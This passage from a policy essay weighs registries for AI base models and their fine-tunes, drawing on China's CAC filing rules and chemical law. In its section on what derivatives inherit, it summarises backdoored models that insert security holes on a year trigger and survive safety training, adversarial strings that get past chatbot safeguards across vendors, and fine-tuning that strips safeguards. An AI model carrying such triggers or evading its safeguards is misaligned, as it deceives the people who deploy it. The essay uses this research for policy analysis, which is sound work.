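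Many of these models are adapters for Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of image generators. Someone with a good home computer can make an adapter from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes. Testing the base would not reveal who the victims will be, since it may not have been trained on any pictures of them. A registry entry could include a warning that people can easily adapt the base to imitate a real person, but that is true of most good image generators, so the warning would not help anyone find the harmful adapters. The 2024 registry would not have included either family anyway, because the models are far below its thresholds.

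### What derivatives inherit

Derivatives keep a good deal of their base's behavior. In the *SafeGene* experiments, the original models already had an average attack success rate of about 32%, roughly four-fifths of the rate after fine-tuning. A developer who starts from a base with weak safeguards will probably end up with a product that has weak safeguards, unless they strengthen them.

Hidden flaws can survive further training too. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. If someone planted such a trigger in a popular base model, its fine-tunes might well carry it, and their makers would have no reason to look for it.

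Related models can also share weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) developed strings of text that got past the safeguards of Vicuna, the chatbot built on Llama and trained on ChatGPT conversations. The same strings worked on several other companies' models, and much better on OpenAI's than on some others. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. A security warning about one model could therefore be relevant to the model whose answers it was trained on and to others trained on that model's answers, as well as to models with the same base.

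Problems in a base model's training data affect the base and all its derivatives. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web images. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had drawn its training data from that index. The finding raised the same concern about every fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a fine-tune's maker could not have discovered the problem by checking their own training data. The same applies if a court decides that a base's developer used copyrighted books illegally.

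So a base model's entry is more useful for warning about its derivatives than for giving reassurance about them. EPA's models are likewise most useful for picking out the substances that need a closer look.

A warning about a flaw in a base would tell downstream developers what to test for, though it wouldn't prove that a particular derivative has the flaw. Suppose a researcher finds a hidden trigger in the base of the bank's assistant. The start-up could check within minutes whether the assistant responds to the trigger, whereas it might have searched for years without knowing what to look for. Getting the warning to the start-up depends on somebody having recorded which base it used.

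## What happened when China tied applications to filed models?

China already requires part of that record. A company that offers the Chinese public an app built on another developer's model must display the model's name and government filing number, either prominently or on the product's details page. The developer must first have taken the model through a government review. These rules put into practice much of what Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023, and parts of them have been in effect since August of that year.

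### Filing and registration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which it issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. The draft measures also referred to developing generative AI products, but the final text refers only to using the technology to provide a service, according to Han Kun Law Offices' comparison of the two versions (2023).

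A company needs a filing (备案) if it offers the public a generative service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes ordinary chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced together the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024:

1. The company tests its own model and writes up the results. It attaches its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions.
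2. It gives the provincial branch of the CAC accounts for trying out the model before launch.
3. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
4. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and publishes it.

The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing. Bit Wise also found that the procedure kept changing, so a company filing today may face a different one.

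An app that directly calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise, can use a lighter procedure called registration (登记), in which its developer deals only with the local branch of the CAC. The CAC describes this procedure in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of completed filings, and a Guangzhou city government guide defines it in nearly the same words.

Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* advises foreign companies that a product that directly uses a filed model will probably need only registration. The official definition supports this advice. A company that follows the advice picks its base model from the CAC's list, as supporters of a user duty hope.

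Both procedures exist alongside an older one, algorithm filing, which began in 2022 with recommendation systems. A product that combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms needs the newer filing for the model and algorithm filing for the other two (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Han Kun's 2026 survey of China's AI rules explains that companies that only supply the technology may also have to file an algorithm. Baidu, for instance, filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and again for the version it sells to businesses. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed regarded algorithm filing as largely a formality.

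### The duty to build on a filed model

In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Under clause 6(a), providers who base a service on a third party's foundation model "shall use a foundation model that has been filed with the main oversight department".

Unlike the 2024 American design, the clause had no size threshold. If a model wasn't on the CAC's list, an app developer could not use it for a public service and didn't need to work out whether it was small enough to be exempt.

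The following year the government turned the technical document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on November 1, 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has no equivalent of clause 6(a) in its model safety chapter. Another chapter recommends that services with an interactive interface disclose which foundation model they use, and requires them to give users summary information about their models.

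The standard's preface and introduction don't explain the change. The drafters may have thought the clause unnecessary because the CAC's own procedures already had the same effect, but that is a guess.

The duty still seems to apply in practice. An app developer can use the lighter track only if the underlying model has been filed, and the CAC still tells developers to display that model's filing number. CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) also advises government departments to adopt only products that have completed filing for general jobs such as answering the public's questions and drafting documents. For specialised work such as supporting law enforcement, departments may train their own models.

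However, the flat prohibition may be gone. A company that builds on an unfiled foreign model could now argue that the standard's model safety chapter doesn't stop it from taking the finished service through a full filing. That argument might fail. The guide for government departments also says they must use foundation models from "lawful sources" when they provide AI services, and the CAC could decide that an unfiled model doesn't qualify. Yin and colleagues add that the regulator tends to be more cautious about products that depend on foreign services or infrastructure.

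### Fine-tunes and self-hosted copies

Suppose the start-up with the customer-service assistant is Chinese. Its regulatory route depends on how it uses the base model, and the rules are clearer about some arrangements than others.

| What the start-up or its customer does | Likely procedure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the public an app that calls a filed model through an API | Registration | Official definition |
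| Offers the public an app that runs on the start-up's own unmodified copy of a filed open model | Unclear | "In some other way" might cover it |
| Offers the public an app that runs on a fine-tune of a filed model | Probably full filing | The app no longer calls the filed model directly |
| Uses an assistant only among a bank's own staff | Usually neither | The Interim Measures cover services to the public |

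The definition of registration doesn't mention fine-tuning. The natural reading is that a fine-tuned model needs full filing, because the model the start-up runs is no longer the one officials tested. On that reading, any change to the weights disqualifies an app from the lighter registration process, even if the model was fine-tuned on 100 million tokens of harmless customer-service transcripts.

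That would be expensive for the start-up, but it would fix one of the main weaknesses of registering only base models. Officials would test the fine-tune itself instead of inferring its behaviour from the base model's results, and they might catch the accidental loss of safeguards that ordinary fine-tuning can cause. The start-up would also have a strong incentive to leave the weights alone and steer the model with written instructions, which can change its behaviour considerably without triggering a filing.

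Unmodified copies are harder to classify because a filing covers a whole service, including its blocked keywords and user agreement, which the CAC reviews. Under the 2025 standard, providers should also monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly ask for illegal material. A start-up that downloads the weights gets none of these safeguards, so its copy could give answers that the filed service would have blocked, even with identical weights.

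Many organisations run such copies. Zhejiang University built an assistant on DeepSeek-V3 as part of a wave of local deployments by universities, according to 李 and 徐's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's note on the legal risks of deploying DeepSeek. The note explains that providers whose services could influence opinion or mobilise people must file and carry out a safety assessment.

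Businesses don't always realise they have to do anything. In August 2026, the lawyers 朱 and 吕 wrote in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch a product as soon as they have connected it to a model.

The original developer gets easier treatment. Under the 2025 standard, providers are supposed to set up a procedure for repeating their own safety assessments after "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define "important". The Interim Measures also require providers to update their filings when the details change. But the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists one changed filing, when more than 1,100 services had already been filed. Developers commonly update their models several times a year, so most updates evidently don't lead to a recorded change.

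The EU's guidelines also treat later training by the original provider more leniently than later training by an outsider. The gap may be wider in China, where an outsider could have to go through the whole procedure for a small fine-tune that the EU would ignore.

### Registration or licensing?

Bit Wise points out that two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the filing system in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many companies only have to register their safety assessments with local offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treat the process more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe.

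The wording of the law supports Zhang. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms gave companies ten working days after launch to file, so the filing was a notice. The Interim Measures apply the same procedure to providers of generative AI. They also require providers to get any licence needed under other laws, but don't create a new one for generative AI.

But Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for full filings. Officials get access to the model before the public does, and they can keep it offline until it behaves as they want, without ever formally rejecting it. One lawyer explained that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may have to repeat this for a long time. Zhang's description fits the lighter registration track better, and perhaps algorithm filing too.

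A duty to register can therefore become something close to a licence without any change in its wording. In China, officials began testing without a new law, and one of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law-making might follow. EPA's review of new chemicals also became more like a licence, but only after Congress passed a law.

McKernon and colleagues preferred registration to licensing because nobody could yet say what a safe model looks like. The CAC avoids this problem by using a narrower test, mostly of whether the model produces forbidden content. The 2025 standard lists 31 risks and recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled output must be free of those risks. Anyone with the list can count the bad answers, but no similar count would show whether a model could help somebody design a virus.

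Even this narrower review takes a lot of work. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. It had accepted fewer than 200 models by then and has since accepted more than a thousand others. The published record doesn't show whether it did this by adding staff and outside testers or by reviewing each model faster.

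### What the counts show

The CAC announces its totals every two months. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the end-of-2024 totals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February, and Digital Policy Alert also gives the additions for March and April. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the June totals in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the August totals two months later. The October figures are from the CAC's notice.

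| Date | Filings (total) | Registrations (total) | Filings added since previous row | Registrations added since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 302 | 105 | | |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 | 446 | 330 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 | 48 | 46 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 | 72 | 49 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | 120 | 68 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 124 | 133 |
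| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 133 | 224 |

The growth in filings shows that companies take the system seriously. Beijing had 325 by October 28, about a quarter of the national total, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

But if a few base models supported a large number of apps, there should be far more registrations than filings, and there are still fewer registrations. Some companies may fine-tune their models and so need filings of their own. Others may call a filed model without registering, or may sell only to businesses and assume that the rules don't apply to them. The totals don't show which explanation is right. If companies are fine-tuning, the CAC is examining derivatives one by one, but if they aren't registering, it is missing most of them.

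The totals also never fall. Each 2026 total equals the previous one plus the new additions, so either no listed service closed in ten months, which is unlikely, or the CAC still counts closed services. The latest total of 1,245 is therefore probably higher than the number of filed services people can use today. EPA's Inventory had a similar problem until the agency began separating active substances from inactive ones.

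The CAC does not publish the number of companies that gave up on filing or are still waiting. The closest thing to an outside check dates from May 2024, when the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed filing, Bit Wise reports. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Even without those 60, there were more than 100 unfiled models whose status nobody outside the government could determine.

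### The 2026 campaign

On April 30, 2026, the CAC began a four-month campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. The first phase's targets included failure to complete model filing, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated content, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026).

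*China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign against disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature, and low-grade AI output that officials call "digital swill". The article mentions checks on models' registration only near the end.

新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports the first results, which the CAC published on July 6. Officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal or harmful information, dealt with more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down more than 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets.

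The 6 million items are clearly content, and the nine datasets are training data. Only the 14,000 products could include many unfiled models, and the CAC doesn't say how many. That figure is about nine times the number of filings and registrations at the end of June, so many products are plainly outside the system or breaking its rules. But the CAC could have acted against a product because it had no filing, didn't label its images or had poor filters. "Acted against" could also mean anything from a warning to removal.

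The provinces' accounts have the same gap. Beijing took down a batch of apps and accounts for breaking the rules but didn't say which rules. Zhejiang worked on filters, training data and data poisoning. The clearest step on filing came from a company, Huawei, which added a check for filing and labelling to its app store's review.

The campaign may nevertheless have pushed developers to register. They added 68 registrations in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October, while filings rose much less. This would be expected if app developers who had ignored registration, the lighter procedure, began completing it, perhaps because app stores had started asking for it. The figures don't prove that the campaign caused the increase, because the number of AI apps was growing anyway and local offices may have cleared a backlog.

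The second phase turned to fake news, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online commenters. Lawyers also see content as the main trigger for punishment. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled public services, particularly those with many users or illegal output. They cite as a serious case the AI service Alien Chat, whose founder faces criminal prosecution because it generated pornography. An unfiled app with few users and inoffensive answers probably runs a much smaller risk.

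### What the review leaves out

The 31 risks in the 2025 standard give a fair idea of what the system is for. Eight concern political, violent, sexual or other banned content, and nine concern discrimination. Twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

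No entry deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although some answers about them would presumably count as endangering national security or as content that other laws prohibit. Under the 2024 technical document, providers were also supposed to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons. Officials have never published the contents of their own tests, so they may test for some of this, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected them to concentrate on content.

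A derivative could therefore pass the Chinese review and still be dangerous in the ways that most worry supporters of an AI registry. For example, a model fine-tuned on virology papers might answer every political question to the CAC's satisfaction. The agency might also hold back a harmless model because it discusses Chinese history too freely.

The focus on public services also leaves out models that aren't offered to the public, such as a bank's internal assistant, even if the assistant is a fine-tune that nobody outside the bank has tested. The boundary is uncertain, since some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials had applied the procedure to products meant only for business customers. The rule makes business products easier to launch than public ones, so some companies may concentrate on selling to businesses, where the CAC sees less.

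The CAC has even less control over downloaded weights. A person in Shanghai who removes the safety training from an open model and runs the result at home provides no service to anyone. Chinese developers also publish models such as Kimi K3 worldwide, so a start-up in Brazil can fine-tune one and sell the result to Brazilians without dealing with the CAC. The July results mention open-source datasets but no open-weight models.

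China has rules for some models that run on people's own devices. Ten of the services that completed filing between July and October 2026 run on mobile phones. Under the 2025 standard, the user must activate such a service through an official channel, and the phone must check the output against a list of keywords, keep safety logs and receive updates when it connects to a network. A phone maker can build in these safeguards because it controls the software around the model, but someone who downloads only the weights can leave them all out.

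If the CAC discovered a serious flaw in a filed model, it could order the developer to shut the model down, and every app that called it through an API would stop working immediately. The numbers that apps have to display would help local offices find the model's other registered users. But a company running its own copy could keep using it until somebody noticed. A company that had fine-tuned the model would hold a separate filing, so the CAC could trace it quickly only if that filing named the parent model.

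## Who can be made to check registration, and what escapes them?

China's internet regulator would need help from app stores, local offices and other companies to deal with copies of a flawed model. Chemical regulators also rely on others for much of their checking, but they have a large advantage because most chemicals leave a factory or pass through a port, where inspectors can look, before anyone uses them.

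### How chemical law gets people to check

The U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* places the duty to notify EPA mainly on companies that make or import chemicals. Companies that just process chemicals must notify EPA if they plan a significant new use.

Customers have a lighter duty. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* makes it unlawful to "use for commercial purposes" a substance that the user "knew or had reason to know" somebody had made or sold in breach of the main TSCA rules. This is TSCA's closest equivalent to the user duty that Hadfield and colleagues proposed for AI, but it requires less. It doesn't cover somebody who uses an illegal solvent at home. A business doesn't have to search the Inventory before every purchase, although one that ignored an obvious warning would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know.

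Companies must also keep records and let inspectors in, and refusing is itself a violation. The statute sets a maximum civil penalty of $37,500 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and each day a violation continues counts as another violation.

Importers must sign a statement that every chemical in a shipment complies with TSCA or is not subject to it. According to eCFR's *Chemical substances import policy*, customs officers refuse entry until they have the statement, and detain a shipment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The importer of an illegal shipment must bring it into compliance, export it, destroy it or abandon it.

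Importers don't always know what is in a mixture. EPA expects them to ask the supplier, who may list the ingredients or at least state that they comply. If the shipment still turns out to be illegal, an importer who has written evidence that it honestly tried to check may get a lower penalty or none.

A duty to check registration would suit a bank that buys a customer-service assistant from a start-up. The bank could ask which base model the assistant uses, look it up in the register and keep the answer on file. If the start-up lied, the authorities could pursue the start-up rather than the bank. But a lazy buyer could collect signed statements without reading them, so the law would have to specify how much checking is enough.

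### The Dover Chemical case

A company that has filed its paperwork can still end up in a dispute over what the paperwork covers. Chlorinated paraffins are chains of carbon atoms with chlorine attached, and manufacturers use them in metal-cutting fluids, plastics and paints. By 2012 the last American factories making them belonged to Dover Chemical, an Ohio company that had started production before TSCA existed.

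Dover told EPA about its products in 1978, when the agency was compiling the first Inventory. The Inventory has an entry for "alkanes, chloro" that doesn't specify the length of the carbon chains. Companies relied on that entry for decades, according to lawyer Lynn Bergeson's column *EPA Fines Dover Chemical $1.4 Million* (Chemical Processing, 2012).

In December 2009 EPA sent Dover a notice of violation. In Lubes'n'Greases' *Dover, EPA Settle CP Violation*, Dover says EPA claimed that the company's 1978 descriptions weren't detailed enough. If so, products Dover had been selling openly for over thirty years were legally new, and Dover had been making them without permission. Bergeson explains that EPA no longer accepted a broad entry if the manufacturer knew, or should have known, that a more specific description would fit better.

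Chain length matters because the hazards differ. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dover Chemical Corporation in Ohio to Pay $1.4 Million for Unauthorized Production*, short-chain paraffins last a long time in the environment, build up in wildlife and people, and poison aquatic animals at low concentrations. Medium and long chains may raise similar concerns, but the evidence was less clear.

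The two sides settled in February 2012, and Dover paid $1.4 million without admitting liability. According to EPA's *Dover Chemical Company Settlement* (2012), the company also had to stop making short-chain paraffins and send premanufacture notices for any other paraffins it wanted to keep making.

Dover pointed out that it didn't have to withdraw any of its current products. EPA's review of three of the notices, *Standard Review Risk Assessment on Medium-chain and Long-chain Chlorinated paraffin PMN submissions*, is dated December 2015, six years after the notice of violation.

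The penalty was modest too. At $37,500 a day, $1.4 million is the maximum for about 37 days of a single violation.

An AI registry could easily lead to the same kind of argument. Suppose an entry covers a "family" of models, as the 2024 design allows, and lists most members by name only. Five years later, a company sells a heavily altered version and insists that the old entry covers it. Listing exact files could avoid the argument, but then every harmless update would be unlisted.

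The case also suggests a way to find unregistered models. Bergeson thought it showed that EPA was cross-checking the reports companies file under different programmes. An AI regulator could compare the register with data-centre records, or with what companies tell their investors. That would work for the largest developers, but hardly for someone who fine-tunes a model on a rented computer and files no reports.

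### What chemical inspectors find

ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) gives the details behind the finding that a third of the substances in imported mixtures lacked a REACH registration. During 2024, inspectors checked 1,211 imported substances for registration. About a third were exempt, for instance because the company imported less than a tonne a year. Of the 803 that needed registration, 146 (18%) were imported in breach of the rules, nearly always because nobody had registered them.

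The rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for those in mixtures. Textination's *ECHA* (2025), which reproduces the agency's press release, reports that importers of mixtures with unregistered ingredients often didn't know what they were selling. A company that buys an AI product several steps removed from the base model's developer is in a similar position.

Three other sets of checks are relevant to whether downstream sellers and online shops follow the rules. ECHA's *Forum REF-8 project report on enforcement of CLP, REACH and BPR duties* (2021) covers products that inspectors found on sale online in 2020. *Tillsyn 3/26* (2026), from Sweden's chemicals agency, Kemikalieinspektionen, gives laboratory results for toys, jewellery, electronics and soft plastic goods sold online. ChemRadar (2026) summarises a project on hazardous mixtures, whose importers and downstream users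 must send poison centres a full list of ingredients.

| Checks | Sample | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of imports (ECHA) | 803 substances | 18% |
| Restricted substances sold online (ECHA) | 2,629 products | 78% |
| Banned levels of chemicals in goods sold online (Kemikalieinspektionen) | 139 articles | 26% from ordinary online shops, 64% from marketplaces, 72% from drop-shippers |
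| Ingredient lists for poison centres (ChemRadar) | 1,597 mixtures | 19% of companies had sent no list |

None of these figures is an estimate for the whole market, because ECHA's inspectors deliberately looked for products likely to break the rules, and on the web they could often see a violation before opening an inspection. The most common kind was a shop offering the general public a chemical that only professionals may buy, such as one that causes cancer. In the 2020 project, 95% of the substances and mixtures checked for restrictions failed, compared with 25% of finished articles. ECHA suggests that articles did better partly because inspectors often need laboratory tests to find violations in them.

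Model inspectors would have the same difficulty. They could see at a glance that a web page has no registration number, but would have to run tests to discover that a properly labelled model has lost its safeguards.

The Swedish figures are more useful for deciding whom to regulate. A drop-shipper takes orders and has a distant supplier post the goods, so it may never handle what it sells. An ordinary shop chooses its stock, has a reputation to protect and is easier for the authorities to find. These differences may not explain the results, because the sellers may also have offered different goods. But the results fit the idea that a duty to check works best on businesses that know their suppliers and expect to keep trading.

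The import project depended heavily on customs. In 80% of the registration checks, customs officers gave chemical inspectors records of past imports, and the inspectors then followed up with the importers. This method and the much rarer joint checks at the border each found violations in 14% of cases. When inspectors caught an illegal product before its release, the authorities nearly always kept it out or made the importer fix it first.

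People don't declare model downloads to the government, so a regulator would have to start from hosting sites' records, app listings or business contracts. Some users would appear in none of them.

The amount of checking also varies between countries. In the import project, Belgium carried out 428 inspections and Estonia 9. In November 2026, the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* found that a third of member states do no checks to enforce chemicals law's restrictions on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals".

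### Possible checkpoints for models

Six kinds of organisation could check whether a model is registered, but at present the law rarely requires any of them except the developer to do so.

| Who could check | What they can see | What they could refuse | What the law requires in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training runs and tests, and its API customers | API access | Documentation in the EU, safety disclosures in California, and review before public launch in China |
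| Hosting site | The files, the uploader's description and the number of downloads | To host or list a model | In the EU, a way to report illegal content, but no registration check |
| Cloud provider | Who is paying, and how many chips they use for how long | Computing power | American export controls limit some foreign access to chips, but no registration check |
| App store | The app and whatever its developer declares | To list the app | No registration check in the EU or US |
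| Business customer | The contract, the seller's answers and how the product behaves | To buy | No general registration check in the EU or US |
| Public buyer | The same, plus any documents it demands from bidders | To buy | Some rules in the EU, and official guidance in China |

Hosting sites are the most promising place to check the registration of open-weight derivatives. Hugging Face can't inspect hundreds of thousands of models by hand, but it could require every uploader to name a parent model and could hide any upload that doesn't name one. It could also remove a model and its known copies when a regulator reports a danger.

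For chemicals, the ECHA report on online sales similarly recommended that the European Commission make online marketplaces responsible and liable for illegal offers, instead of leaving inspectors to chase each seller. When authorities took action on a product, the most common remedy was already to remove the offer from the website, which they did for 2,140 products.

A more recent check of online marketplaces shows that getting a site to register is easier than getting complete information into its listings. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products. About 91% of the marketplaces had registered with the EU's product safety portal and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. But more than four in ten of the listings lacked required information.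 Hugging Face might likewise comply fully while many of its uploaders left out the parent model or made one up.

Cloud providers are much better placed to notice a new base model than a fine-tune. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. The start-up's fine-tune, at 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, would take:

(4.2 × 10^19) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours on one chip

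Training a base model at the 2024 registry's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for more than nine months. A cloud provider would almost certainly notice a job that large. Fine-tuning that model would look like thousands of other small jobs, and the provider usually has no right to read its customers' files.

California's vetoed SB 1047 reflected this difference. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, but not customers who rented only a few chips.

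App stores already review apps before listing them, so they could also ask for the base model's registration number. Huawei has started checking for filing during China's campaign against unfiled and badly run AI services. But an app store sees only what the developer declares, and many business products are never distributed through one.

Business customers have the most influence over a start-up because they can withhold payment. A bank can demand the name of the base model, a right to audit and a promise to report changes. Smaller buyers, such as a hairdresser who pays $20 a month for a booking assistant, have to accept the standard terms, and it would be silly to fine them if the supplier had named the wrong model. A fair rule would require checks only above some contract size or, like TSCA, penalize only buyers who had reason to know of the violation.

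Governments can also start with their own purchases, which doesn't require a new law for the private sector. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act bars public authorities from using a system classed as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, if they find it missing from the EU's database. This is very close to the proposed user duty, although it covers finished systems and not base models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

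### What the EU can do to a developer

The EU has gone furthest among Western governments in giving a regulator direct powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission can use three powers under the AI Act, as well as fines:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these don't settle the matter, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, and may ask for access through an API or to the source code.
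3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers were only four months old at the start of December, so they have little track record. On paper, they are enough to shut off a model that runs on its developer's servers.

Enforcement is much weaker for open weights. A developer can delete its download page, but it can't recall copies that people already have. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are also limited to the models' providers, a group that rarely includes people who fine-tune them and doesn't include customers who only use them.

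A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there, so that the AI Office has somebody to contact. REACH lets foreign chemical makers appoint a similar representative, and many do. Of the 803 imported substances in ECHA's project, 357 were legal because a foreign manufacturer's representative had registered them. But those manufacturers had a commercial reason to cooperate, since their European customers needed the registration to import the goods. A developer that gives away its weights has no sales to lose, and the AI Act exempts open-source developers from appointing a representative unless their model poses systemic risk.

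### What escapes

Any rule that relies on these checkpoints will miss some people, most clearly those who already have a copy. If a regulator suspends a model a year after its release, thousands of people may have the weights on their own disks, and many won't hear about the suspension. Businesses that fear an audit would have a reason to stop using the model, but hobbyists and criminals would have much less reason to stop.

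Private use escapes these checks, largely by design. Hadfield now applies the duty to commercial purchasers, and inspecting people's home computers for unregistered chatbots would be expensive and intrusive. Governments can still outlaw private possession of models with no legitimate purpose. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would make it a crime to have an AI model optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. Such a ban doesn't need a register, and banning the few worst kinds of model may be a better answer to private misuse than requiring people to check every model.

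If Hugging Face removed every derivative without a named parent, uploaders could move to a site in a country with no such rule, or share files directly. A government could order internet providers to block the foreign site, but a single person who got past the block could download a model and share copies with anyone. Removal from Hugging Face would still make a model harder to find, which matters for casual users and for businesses that want a reputable source.

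The biggest gap is open-weight models from other countries, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. How much they matter depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

A developer who wanted to avoid American registration could start from Kimi, and would lose little if Kimi were only a short time behind American models. A register that only American developers joined would not stop them, and even a rule that covered Kimi would work only if somebody checked compliance.

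The lag also limits what suspending a closed model could achieve. Suppose a government suspends one because it is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. If open models caught up six months later, anybody could download something comparable. Six months may be enough to fix the most important software, which would make the suspension worthwhile. The government would have to estimate the lag for that particular ability, because an open model can match a closed one's average score and still be worse at a dangerous task.

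Registration is somewhat easier to check for large models because few people own the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even if each parameter is stored in four bits, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to run such a model have to rent computers or pay somebody else to run it, so they become customers of a company that a regulator can reach. Smaller models that fit on a home computer escape this check, and they improve every year.

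### Costs, power and open research

Critics of registration worry first about small developers. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately, and that a single set of rules is unlikely to work for so many and such varied downstream developers. A two-person start-up has to stop building its product to do paperwork that a large laboratory can give to its legal department.

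McKernon and colleagues try to avoid this by asking mainly for information developers already have, and by setting thresholds above every model on the market when they wrote. That answers the objection for their own proposal, which would exempt almost all small developers, but not for a register that covers derivatives, since most developers of derivatives are small. For most of them, the duty would have to be no more than naming the parent model.

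If ten banks each send the start-up a different questionnaire about its base model, answering them could take longer than registering. A standard certificate that every buyer accepts would reduce that work, and so would a rule that a buyer who has checked the certificate has met its duty to check.

A second worry is that registration concentrates power in companies and governments. A cautious buyer will prefer a famous supplier that can offer guarantees and pay compensation, even if a smaller one has a better model. The government gets a list of every important model and perhaps the ability to switch them off, which it could use against a developer whose chatbot criticises the president.

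Keeping registration separate from permission reduces both problems. If the registry has to accept any complete and honest entry, a big company can't lobby for tests that only it can pass. But the "off-switch" that Hadfield now supports brings the danger back. A law that includes it should at least list the permitted grounds for suspension, require published reasons and let developers appeal quickly to a court. Even then, a government that ignores its courts could abuse the power, and how much that risk matters depends on the country.

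Open research raises a harder problem because researchers download models, study them, remove their safeguards and publish what they learn. Much of what is known about how fine-tuning damages safety comes from such work, including BadLlama. If hosting sites faced fines for every unregistered model, they would probably delete any model whose status was in doubt, and an unpaid student would be less likely to contest a deletion than a company with lawyers.

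Limiting the duty to commercial use would protect most of this work. TSCA limits customers' duty in this way, and it also exempts new substances used only for research from the premanufacture notice. But when a researcher publishes a model without safeguards, anyone can get it, whereas a chemist who makes a dangerous substance for an experiment can keep it locked up.

The law could therefore exempt research on a model but not the release of its weights. A student could remove a model's safeguards on a university computer, test the result and publish the findings without telling the government. To upload the weights, the student would have to name the parent model and disclose that the safeguards were gone. For the most dangerous models, the law might allow sharing the weights only with other researchers. That would slow some useful work, because outsiders often find things the original team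 missed. The delay seems justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one that only produces profanity.

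## Can anyone tell which base model a derivative came from?

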